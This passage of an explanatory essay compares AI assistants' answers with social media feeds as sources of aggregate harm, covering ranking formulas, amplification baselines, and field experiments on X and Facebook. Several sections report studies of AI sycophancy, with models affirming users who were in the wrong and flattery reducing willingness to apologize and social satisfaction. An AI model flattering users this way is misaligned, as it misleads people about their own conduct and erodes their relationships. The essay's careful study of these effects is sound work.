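# AI assistant answers and social media feeds compared as sources of aggregate harm

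## What it means to request an answer and to be shown a feed

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that writes replies to questions or instructions given in ordinary language. A social media feed, such as the one in Facebook or TikTok, is a running list of posts, most of them by other people, that the platform's software picks and arranges for each user. Researchers and regulators have worried about feeds for years, partly because a single ranking system chooses what millions of people see, so posts that are each acceptable may do harm in aggregate. The evidence on feeds' effects is mixed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites research pointing both ways on teenagers' well-being, polarization and news consumption. How far the worry about aggregate harm applies to assistants depends first on how assistants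 and feeds work.

A woman with asthma is due for a vaccine next week and is nervous about side effects. She asks an AI assistant, "is this vaccine safe if I have asthma?", reads the answer and closes the app. Her brother, who isn't due for the vaccine and hasn't asked about it, is scrolling through football clips on the bus when his feed shows him a video of a stranger describing the three days of fever she had after getting it. He watches to the end. The feed shows him two similar videos that evening and another the next day.

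The sister chose to ask about the vaccine and when to ask, and the assistant wrote the text she read in response to her question. Her brother chose neither the subject nor the timing of the vaccine video he watched, which had already appeared in thousands of other feeds.

### Retrieval and filtering, pull and push

Computer scientists had names for these two situations long before either product existed. *Information filtering and information retrieval* (Belkin and Croft, 1992) compares them. In information retrieval, a person notices a gap in what she knows and searches a collection of documents with a query. In information filtering, the system keeps a profile of a person's lasting interests and passes on new documents that match it as they arrive. The person with the query is actively looking, while the person with the profile engages in what Belkin and Croft call "relatively passive forms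 of information-seeking behavior".

Belkin and Croft listed five differences between retrieval and filtering. Retrieval serves a one-time goal, while filtering serves a long-term one. Retrieval researchers take for granted that a query expresses the user's need imperfectly, whereas filtering researchers assumed that a profile could correctly state what someone wants. Retrieval collects and organizes texts, while filtering distributes them. Retrieval searches a fairly fixed database, and filtering selects from a moving stream. Retrieval responds to what the user does within one session, while filtering follows changes over many sessions. Belkin and Croft added that designers of filtering systems cannot always assume a motivated user, and that filtering raises privacy questions to which retrieval research had paid almost no attention.

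The assumption about profiles is out of date. The brother never declared an interest in vaccines, but the platform's software inferred one after he let a single video run. *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* already treats what users do as a form of implicit feedback, and it ties filtering to "push" services and retrieval to "pull" services. From here on, pull delivery means that the user asks and the service responds, and push delivery means that the service decides what to show a user, and when, without a request.

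Belkin and Croft's subtitle called retrieval and filtering two sides of the same coin because both compare a description of what a person wants with descriptions of texts. Both also pick from texts that somebody has already written, while an assistant can also compose new text. So the sister's answer differs from the brother's video both in who started the exchange and in how the words were produced. These differences are independent, since a company can push text that its model has written, and search engines have let people pull text written by others for decades.

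### How software builds a feed

Feeds are a kind of recommender system, which Stray and colleagues describe as an algorithm that selects, filters and personalizes content, often without any explicit query. When the brother opens his app, the software first gathers recent posts from accounts he follows and posts by strangers that seem to suit people like him. It drops any that break the platform's rules, then predicts how he would react to each of the rest, for instance how likely he is to like, comment on or share it.

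That kind of prediction was in use by 1994. *GroupLens*, a system for online discussion groups, collected readers' numerical ratings of articles, found which readers gave similar ratings, and used those readers' ratings to predict how much someone would like a new article. Modern feeds rely much more on behavior than on ratings, but the logic is similar.

Next comes a score. A simple version multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

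score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

Suppose a like counts 1, a comment 5 and a share 10 (all the numbers here are made up). A health agency's notice about the vaccine has a 4% chance of a like from the brother, a 0.2% chance of a comment and a 0.3% chance of a share, so it scores 0.08. The fever video has chances of 3%, 2% and 1%, so it scores 0.23. Feed ranking means scoring the available posts for each user and showing them in order of score, which puts the video well above the notice. This particular sum doesn't measure whether either post is accurate or typical. A company could add a term for that, but it would then have to say what it wants the feed to achieve. Stray and colleagues ask what a feed should aim at if not engagement, and they treat that choice as a hard problem in its own right.

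Push delivery is useful for news. Stray and colleagues point out that people cannot find news by query alone, because they do not know what has happened. If the manufacturer recalls a batch of the vaccine, the sister will not think to ask about it.

### How an assistant builds an answer

No pool of finished answers waits for the sister's question. The service puts together an input from several parts and the model writes from it. The parts are these:

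1. The model's weights, which are billions of numbers that fix how the model turns text into more text. Developers set them in two stages, as Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, explain. In pre-training the model learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text. In post-training the developers push it toward replies that count as good ones and away from some that they consider harmful or dangerous.
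2. System instructions, a text from the company that goes to the model along with every query.
3. Retrieved pages. The service may run a web search and add what it finds. This is likely in the sister's case: in an interview that Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI* in November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that ChatGPT does a web search for health questions where the information has to be current and factual.
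4. Assistant memory, meaning stored information about the user that the service feeds into later answers. Dots, an assistant that OpenAI launched in September 2026, draws on a user's past ChatGPT conversations to remember preferences, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*.
5. The user's own words, including whatever she wrote earlier in the conversation.

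The model then produces the answer a word at a time (strictly, a token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one). At each step it computes

P(next word | instructions, pages, memory, conversation so far)

which is a probability for every word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The weights do not appear among the inputs because they define the function P itself. Since the software usually draws from the probabilities at random, two people who type the same sentence may get somewhat different wording.

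Everyone who uses the same version of the service shares the same model weights, and according to Chatterji and colleagues, the system instructions accompany every query. Memory and phrasing differ from user to user. Retrieved pages are partly shared, since people with similar questions will probably get many of the same ones. Because of this sharing, we can expect correlated answers, meaning that answers to different users tend to be right or wrong together because the same model, or similar models, wrote them.

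### Two forms of aggregate harm

Aggregate harm appears only across many people or many exposures, even though each output may be acceptable on its own. The fever videos are a fair example. Each may be true, and a moderator would have no good reason to take any of them down.

One form of aggregate harm builds up in a single user through repeated exposure. Suppose the brother sees forty fever videos in two months and hardly any by people who felt fine, because people who feel fine rarely make videos about it. The combined effect of the videos, rather than any single one, leads him to believe that most people get seriously ill after the vaccine.

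The other form is harm across people, which occurs when many users move in the same direction. Suppose every sentence of the assistant's answer about asthma is correct, but it opens with the warnings and so reads as slightly too alarming. A million people with asthma read it, and one in two hundred puts off a vaccination appointment as a result. The answer has then delayed 5,000 vaccinations, though a doctor might have found it acceptable. The harm doesn't build up in any one person, because each reads the answer only once.

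Harm can accumulate in one person without occurring across many people, and the reverse is also possible. A man who talks to an assistant every night for a year may drift into some odd conviction while other users drift elsewhere or not at all. Rebutting a claim about one form of harm can therefore leave the other unaddressed. "She only asked once" is a good answer to a charge of accumulation, but it doesn't address the harm across the 5,000. Similarly, "Everyone sees something different" has some force against a claim of harm across people, but it doesn't address what happened to the brother. Ranked feeds can plausibly cause both forms at once, which may be why debates about social media often did not need to separate them.

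### Amplification, and the missing baseline

People who study feeds have a measure for what ranking adds. Amplification is the extra exposure that an item gets from ranking, compared with a stated baseline:

amplification = exposure under ranking ÷ exposure under the baseline

A common baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. If the fever video gets 30,000 views in the ranked feed and would have had 10,000 in the chronological one, its amplification is 3. A value below 1 means that ranking reduced the item's views. The choice of baseline is debatable, since a chronological feed favors accounts that post all day. Still, the comparison can be measured, because the posts exist whether or not anyone ranks them, and a platform can show each feed to a different group of users and count the views.

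The denominator is harder to determine for an answer than for a feed, because a video still exists without the ranking but an answer doesn't exist without the model. It depends on what the sister would have read instead, which might be a page of search results, the leaflet in the box, or nothing. If 60 in 100 answers to her question mention a certain rare side effect, and 40 in 100 people who used a search engine instead would have read about it, the ratio is 1.5. If she would have read the leaflet, and the leaflet always mentions the side effect, the ratio is 0.6, and the assistant has played down the risk. If she would have read nothing, the denominator is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

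All of these comparisons are legitimate, but a claim that assistants "amplify" some opinion or fear has no definite meaning until the person making it specifies which comparison they are using. Researchers can compare one version of a model with the next, which is useful for measuring changes in the assistant but doesn't show how much it adds to what people would have come across anyway.

### Products between the two ends

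A good deal of what people use lies somewhere between the sister's question and the brother's feed.

| Product | Who sets the subject | Who sets the moment | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feed | The platform | The user opens the app, the platform fills it | Existing posts |
| Search engine | The user | The user | Existing pages |
| Assistant's answer | The user | The user | The model |
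| Suggested follow-up question | The assistant proposes, the user accepts | The user | The model |
| Scheduled briefing | The user in outline, the service in detail | The user, once | The model |
| Proactive assistant | Often the service | Often the service | The model |

Search engines are a form of pull delivery because they require a query, and Stray and colleagues note that their results tend to be much less personalized than a recommender's. But they score and order pages much as a feed does with posts, and a page ranked tenth gets few readers, regardless of who searches.

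Suggested follow-up questions are harder to classify. After four paragraphs on asthma, the assistant offers to explain which side effects send people to hospital, and the sister taps yes. Formally this is pull, because she made a request. But she did not think of the question and might have gone to bed without asking it. Although one such offer matters little, someone who accepts several a day is partly reading about subjects the service chose.

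Belkin and Croft mention selective dissemination of information, an early library service that sent people new documents matching a standing profile, and they found it hard to distinguish from filtering. A standing order to an AI assistant works similarly. InfoCity's *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus* (2026), a Russian-language report on Dots, gives a daily morning digest of the main news as one example. The user asks once and the service then chooses each day's items, so each delivery is further removed from the original request. Dots also goes beyond standing orders, into the last row of the table, since OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that these assistants will "find ways to help before you ask".

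### How many people ask, and for what

ChatGPT has the best public usage figures. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, counted more than 700 million weekly users at the end of July 2025, but cautioned that there are somewhat more accounts than people. By late September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). According to *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report from TVN24, Google has claimed a billion monthly users for its Gemini app and Meta more than a billion for Meta AI. Those numbers are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one, because a monthly count includes people who use a service only once that month.

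To study what people want from an assistant, Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations, dating from May 2024 to mid-2025. They checked its classifications against human judgments on a separate, public set of conversations. About 49% of messages were Asking (seeking information or advice), 40% were Doing (such as requests to draft an email), and 11% were Expressing (with no request). Asking was growing faster than Doing. The sample leaves out minors, business accounts and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training, so the results describe only adult consumers. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If 49% of those were Asking, users made close to 1.3 billion requests for information or advice a day.

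Chatterji and colleagues also sort messages by topic. Seeking Information, which rose from 14% to 24% of use in the year to July 2025, covers facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for a marathon. Practical Guidance, which held steady at about 29%, covers advice that the assistant fits to the person. A question about the vaccine's approved dose would count as Seeking Information, but the sister's question probably counts as Practical Guidance because it mentions asthma.

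More recent figures cover only search. Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT now handles roughly one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google, and that OpenAI counts a search whenever a question sends ChatGPT to the web. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* pointed out that he did not name the Google figure, the period or the regions behind the comparison. The article also reports an outside estimate from February 2026 by Ahrefs, a firm that sells search data, which put ChatGPT at about 12% of Google's volume. Ahrefs took 2.5 billion prompts a day, treated 65% of them as queries people used to type into Google, and compared the result with Google's 5 trillion searches a year. The two estimates count different things at different dates, and the 65% is higher than the share that the underlying research classed as search. Both leave Google well ahead,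 since Ahrefs's figures imply roughly 600 billion ChatGPT searches a year and Fry's one-fifth would be about a trillion if he was using the same Google total.

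## The view that assistants repeat the harms of social media

The brother's fever videos could mislead him even if none of them were false. Some researchers expect assistants to do something similar over months of use, through answers that would each pass a safety check. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper that reports no new experiments, argues this in detail. It examines the trajectory of use, meaning a person's whole sequence of exchanges with an assistant, along with how the system adapts and the person changes.

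Li and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented example of a man who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges his distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read any one of them would approve it. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep validating the same account, learn which explanations he accepts and tailor its reassurance to them. Li and colleagues say plainly that the example is not evidence that assistants generally behave this way.

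They call the corresponding mistake trajectory neglect, which is underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They object specifically to inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample contained no unacceptable replies. This inference is easy to make because a slow decline in someone's willingness to hear other views can't be copied and inspected the way a dangerous answer can. Causes are also hard to establish. If a man grows lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or he may have turned to it because he was already lonely.

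The mechanism comes from social media research. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again. Li and colleagues also borrow the idea of a reinforcing spiral, in which people choose content that fits their views, the content shifts those views, and the shifted views guide the next choice. But another study they cite gives reason for caution. It found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and weak or absent for the rest.

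### The five-step loop

Li and colleagues break the process into five steps that feeds and assistants share.

| Step | In a feed | In an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clicks, follows, time spent on a post, reactions | Requests, corrections, disclosures, return visits |
| Inference | An estimate of the user's interests and likely engagement | A reading of the user's goals, beliefs and circumstances |
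| Personalization | Ranking and selecting available posts | Tailored framing, explanations, questions and advice |
| Influence | Exposure, feedback from other people, visible group norms | Reassurance, recommendations, replies to what the user just said |
| Updating | New ranking signals and new choices by the user | A longer conversation or a changed memory, then the user's next request |

Suppose the distrustful man tells his assistant that a colleague left him off an invitation. A feed would have had to infer this problem from how long he watched a video about toxic coworkers. The assistant hears about it directly and can ask whether it has happened before, so his disclosures become part of the loop. From his answer, the model infers that people keep letting him down, and it frames its advice accordingly. He feels reassured and eats lunch alone. The next day he asks about another colleague,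 describing her with a phrase the assistant gave him. If the service has also stored a note about his unreliable coworkers, that note is used in the new answer too.

The loop does not require the company to retrain the model. Li and colleagues distinguish between adapting within a conversation, retrieving stored information about a user, and changing the model's weights, and their argument depends only on the first two. In the formula for how an assistant picks its next word, the function P stays fixed while the memory and the conversation so far change.

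The difference in the influence row has a benefit and a drawback. A feed shows people each other's reactions, and the outrage study depended on those reactions. An assistant has no audience giving likes, so that mechanism is absent, but there is also no friend who might comment that the colleague probably just forgot.

### Why an assistant's loop might be tighter

Li and colleagues suspect that assistants link observation, adaptation and renewed influence more closely than feeds do. They call this feedback-loop tightening and think four features make it plausible.

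Generation comes first because it changes what personalization can do. A feed can't show the brother a video that answers his particular doubt if nobody has made one, but an assistant can write a reply to that doubt and another when he objects. Semantic inference is the ability to use the meaning of what someone writes. If a user explains why a suggestion was unwelcome or admits to a fear, the assistant can use that to help him or to repeat a framing he has already accepted. If the user has memory switched on, the assistant can carry this information from one session to the next, including any mistaken assumptions. Finally, people use one assistant for work, relationships, shopping and emotional support, so an inference from one part of life can shape advice in another.

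Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say that nobody has demonstrated a difference in the size of the effects. I also think the four features don't favor harm over benefit. A reply written for one user's objection can correct him as precisely as it can flatter him, depending on how the developer trained the model. The features support a weaker claim, that an assistant with a bad tendency has more ways than a feed to fit that tendency to each user.

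*Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made*, an early 2024 essay by Schneier and Sanders on Schneier on Security, makes an older and broader version of the comparison. They name five attributes through which social media harmed society and which they think AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. Surveillance and lock-in are the most relevant to the loop. A personal assistant has to know a great deal about its user to be useful, and a user who moves to a rival service would have to start again without that knowledge. Switching might break the pattern for the distrustful man, but he would lose whatever useful things the assistant had learned.

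Virality applies less well to assistants, because a private answer about a colleague doesn't go viral. The examples given are bots and fake accounts that flood social networks with generated posts, which is a danger of AI-written content on feeds.

### What the trials found

Most of the experimental evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

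Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those whose model endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right, a rise of roughly 25%. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, a drop of roughly 10%. The imagined disputes produced larger effects. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those in the disapproving condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the endorsing condition.

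These results are causal because participants were randomly assigned to a model. They come from a single session, however, so they can't show whether effects accumulate. They do give reason to expect repeated exposure, since participants rated the flattering replies as better and said they were about 13% more likely to return for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers benefit from engagement, so they have little commercial reason to curb the behavior.

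Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested repeated exposure directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI held 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as friendships and sleep. The prompts involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm. All three AIs used the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

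At the outset people generally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group showed a smaller preference for people over the AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 against 5.70. Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d:

d = (difference between the two group averages) ÷ (standard deviation)

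The effects were small by convention (d = 0.19 for advice and 0.20 for satisfaction), or about a fifth of a standard deviation, which measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so it deserves a little less weight than their primary outcomes. They found no significant effect on the time people spent with others, how understood people felt by other humans, or intellectual humility.

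The effects built up less than the phrase "over time" in the paper's title might suggest. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, and most measures taken after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly. The exception was feeling understood by the AI, which rose over the three weeks in both the neutral and sycophantic groups, and more steeply in the sycophantic one. The trial is therefore better evidence that repeated flattery has a lasting effect than that the effect grows, though three weeks is a short time to look for growth.

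The trial also barely tests the tightening hypothesis. The researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation, so the AI carried nothing forward and the loop could run only within a session. Participants encountered the same manner of answering 12 times. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent evidence that personalization can increase sycophancy, so memory might have made the effect larger, but we can't tell from their data by how much.

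Ibrahim and colleagues report from a randomized trial that the sycophantic AI lowered social satisfaction. They attribute 41% of the effect to a narrower gap between how understood people felt by the AI and by other humans. The randomization supports a causal claim about the drop in satisfaction, but this explanation for it rests on an association, because the trial did not randomize how understood people felt.

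In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned how participants interacted with the chatbot and what kind of conversation they had, to test the effects on outcomes like loneliness and socializing. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the updated report, the assigned conditions had no significant effects on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

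The last finding is an association, so it doesn't establish that heavy use harms people. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and someone having a bad month may well talk to it more. The causal part of the experiment produced a null result. That doesn't prove safety, since a four-week trial can miss slow effects, but it should lower confidence that prolonged chatbot use reliably makes people worse off whatever the chatbot is like.

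### One user or many

One objection is that all this concerns harm accumulating in one person, while the worry about social media was also about harm to the public as a whole. Li and colleagues' loop may even counteract harm across people, because the more closely an assistant adapts to each user, the more we might expect users to drift in different directions.

Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects on individuals can add up to large consequences across hundreds of millions of users. If satisfaction with social life follows a bell curve, and people count as dissatisfied when they fall more than one standard deviation below the average, about 16 people in 100 are dissatisfied. If everyone's satisfaction drops by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 21 in 100 fall below that threshold. Among ten million people who take their problems to an assistant, that would be roughly half a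 million more dissatisfied people, though nobody's satisfaction would have dropped by more than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. This calculation assumes that the effect is equal for everyone, that it lasts, and that real assistants flatter as much as the experimental one did. The trial does not establish any of these assumptions.

Still, I think the reply is stronger than it first looks. The average effect in a trial captures only movement in a shared direction, because users who drift in opposite directions cancel out. If people in the sycophantic group end up less satisfied on average, the researchers have found a shared movement. The shared cause would be the response policy, the general rule by which a model answers everyone who asks in a similar way. Under a policy of agreeing, a model tells a man that his sister is selfish and tells his sister that he is, so they reach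 opposite conclusions and both become surer of being right. A company can also change the policy for its users at once, as OpenAI did with the 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew for flattering people too much.

The reply doesn't reach the asthma example, though, where a single answer delays each vaccination without any loop.

### Compared with a friend

The other objection concerns what people would have done without the assistant. Ben Tappin's mid-2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* uses Cheng and colleagues as its opening example. In one experiment, the instructions for their non-sycophantic model included "You believe that the user was in the wrong", so it was not a neutral adviser. The human baseline came from Reddit users and advice columnists, who were strangers to the person asking. Someone who has quarreled with a colleague more often talks to a spouse or a friend,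 and Tappin suggests that such confidants may flatter as much as the sycophantic AI, or more.

Cheng and colleagues' own data give this some support. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. The flattery distorted judgment about equally in both groups. If flattery does the same harm whether people attribute it to a person or an AI, an assistant does extra damage only where it agrees more than the people it replaces, or where it flatters someone whom nobody else would have flattered.

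Tappin argues more broadly that the choice of comparison can change the sign of an effect as well as its size. He describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after GPT-3 and after the stranger, and it didn't fall in the other two groups. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube and unremarkable compared with a stranger. It might look harmful compared with an evening with friends, which the study did not test. Studies of factual questions show a similar pattern. People who explored crime rates and vaccine safety with an older version of ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, but their accuracy was indistinguishable from that of people who searched the internet.

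Tappin notes that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems that cause people to take decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", but he could find no baseline for that "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. The lack of a baseline also makes amplification hard to define for an assistant's answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues partly meet the objection because they compared a flattering AI with one that neither agrees nor disagrees, and flattery still made a difference. But this comparison doesn't show how an AI compares with a friend. They also included a group with no AI, whose members carried on with their lives, which is close to the comparison Tappin wants. However, that group completed only the first and last surveys, and the findings on advice and social satisfaction come from surveys taken in between. For those two outcomes, the trial therefore measured the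 effect of flattery but not the effect of having an assistant.

That comparison is the right one for some purposes, since a developer can control how its model answers but not how frank a user's friends are. Suppose, to invent a number, that people with nobody to talk to would have scored 5.4 on social satisfaction. The sycophantic assistant, at 5.51, would then have done them some good, though without its flattery they would have scored 5.70. Tappin could accept this, since he holds that different comparisons suit different goals. His objection applies to the larger claim that assistants, like feeds before them, are making people worse off overall, which nobody can settle without knowing what assistants are replacing and for whom.

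Even good evidence on how assistants compare with the alternatives may soon be out of date. Tappin observes that widespread adoption changes those alternatives, because the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot. A trial that compares assistants with today's friends would miss part of the harm if assistants also leave people with fewer friends to call.

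## The view that the user's request limits the harm

A more hopeful view of assistants holds that feeds caused aggregate harm because of how they deliver posts, and that pull delivery, in which the user gets an answer only after asking, removes the parts of the process that did the damage. For example, a man who distrusts his coworkers has to open his assistant and ask about them before it can agree with him.

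The platform showed the brother the fever videos without his asking about the vaccine, and other users' reactions spread each video further. Because many people make videos but few get seen, someone who had one bad night after the vaccine has a reason to describe it as three. His sister asked an assistant, and its answer stayed on her own screen. Nobody wrote a scarier answer in the hope that the assistant would choose it over a dull one. The assistant also answers only when asked, which limits how much she reads. Watching one video to the end could bring the brother forty more in two months, while the sister would have to ask forty questions to read forty answers.

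Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to making this argument about politics. Zu argues that people on social media speak to an audience, so visibility, reputation and other people's reactions shape what they post. Someone who asks an assistant about politics usually has a problem to solve, such as understanding a court ruling or writing a letter to an official. Zu accepts that assistants may still persuade people or give them biased information.

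Zu used language models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million assistant conversations from three public collections, dated 2023 to 2025. About 3.9% of the conversations, or roughly 168,000, contained something political, even though Zu's definition is broad enough to cover help with a benefits form. Users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. They weren't typical users, since they had agreed to the release of their conversations, tried out models on a comparison site, or published a chat through a share link. Zu also classified only what users wrote, so we can't tell from the 3.9% how often an assistant's reply had first steered someone toward politics.

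### Field experiments on feeds

The hopeful view depends on the assumption that ranking caused the harm. Researchers can test this by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and comparing them with users whose feeds stay the same. The newest such experiment is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) also studied X. An earlier study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023), covered Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. It had around 40,000 volunteers, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

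| Experiment | Platform and date | People and length | Change to the feed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | 4,965 people, about seven weeks | Ranking turned on or off | On: political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Off: no significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, summer 2024 | 1,256 people, ten days, seven of them with a changed feed | Hostile political posts moved down or added | Down: 2.11 points warmer toward the other party. Added: 2.48 points colder |
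| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, late 2020 | About 40,000 people, about three months | Ranking replaced by newest-first order | No detectable change in polarization or political attitudes |

In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could pay people to stay on one or the other without the company's help. About a quarter of the participants already used the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed for the experiment ended up with more conservative views, on average, than those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable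 effect on political views. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility toward the other party (affective polarization).

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. X's ranking showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts, so they would keep seeing the activists' posts after turning the ranking off. In a small subsample, the chronological feeds of people who had spent the experiment on the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. The explanation isn't certain. Only about 1,200 people who had picked the chronological feed took part, and they may differ from the rest in ways that surveys don't measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

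Piccardi and colleagues changed much less of the feed. Their browser extension used a language model to score each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. It moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut the number they saw by 91%, and added more flagged posts for others. Participants then rated the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

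A shift of two points on that scale is small, though Piccardi and colleagues equate it with about three years of change in hostility between the American parties. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06. Northeastern University, reporting on the version in *Science*, gives the same shift of about two points in each direction. Participants who got additional hostile posts felt angrier and sadder while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

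The null result on Facebook and Instagram conflicts with these findings less than it seems to. Guess and colleagues switched ranking off for people who were used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching it off. A chronological feed also changes many things at once. On Facebook it showed people more political and untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones, and the effects may have canceled out. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that such diffuse changes are why earlier experiments gave mixed results, so they targeted the posts they suspected of doing harm. Targeting may also explain why they could shift hostility between parties in a week, when seven weeks of X's ordinary ranking could not. The studies also differ in platform, year and the platform owner's preferences, and nobody has run all three designs on one platform to separate these factors.

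There is less evidence about creators competing for a high ranking. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, posts averaged 13,212 likes in ranked feeds and 2,781 in chronological ones, so creators who want to appear in ranked feeds have good reason to seek likes. But hostility may not earn more of them. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, while hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

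The premise about feeds holds, but the effect is modest. Ranking on X moved opinions by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in seven weeks, and an assistant that waits for a question can't push a subject in the same way. About half the posts in the ranked X feeds were political, compared with 3.9% of the conversations in Zu's collections. This comparison is rough, because X is an unusually political platform and a post is much shorter than a conversation. The experiment on X also raises a difficulty for the hopeful view. Some users chose to follow activists after the ranking had introduced them, so by the end the posts in their chronological feeds looked like their own demand.

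### What people choose when they search

Search engines provide a test of what happens when users choose the subject. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) compared the links Google Search showed people ("exposure") with the links those people selected ("engagement"). According to Northeastern University, they analyzed 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020.

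Participants' politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news appeared in their search results, and a more consistent one with which results they opened. Tech Policy Press reports that strong partisans on both sides engaged with substantially more partisan and unreliable news than they had seen in their results. People reached unreliable news through Google much less often than by going straight to their favorite sites or following links elsewhere. Quartz notes that the researchers didn't fully clear Google, because it did show some participants highly partisan and unreliable news.

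These results support the hopeful view because they suggest that a service which answers requests adds little to the slant users already have. They apply only partly to assistants. A search engine returns a list of links, so readers can skip those that look dubious or choose those that seem to match their views. An assistant reads the pages and writes one answer, which leaves the user much less to choose from. This could help strong partisans, who can no longer pick out only the most partisan links. But they also depend on the model to make choices they used to make themselves, and the finding that Google showed similar results to people of different politics isn't evidence of how well a model makes those choices.

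### A loaded question and a neutral one

Users also influence their search results through the words they type. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people in total. In one, 768 people gave their beliefs on six topics and then wrote a search query for each. Between 9% and 34% of the queries leaned one way, depending on the topic. They tended to lean toward what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this second group said they had written the query to confirm a belief, so most of the slant seems to be unintentional.

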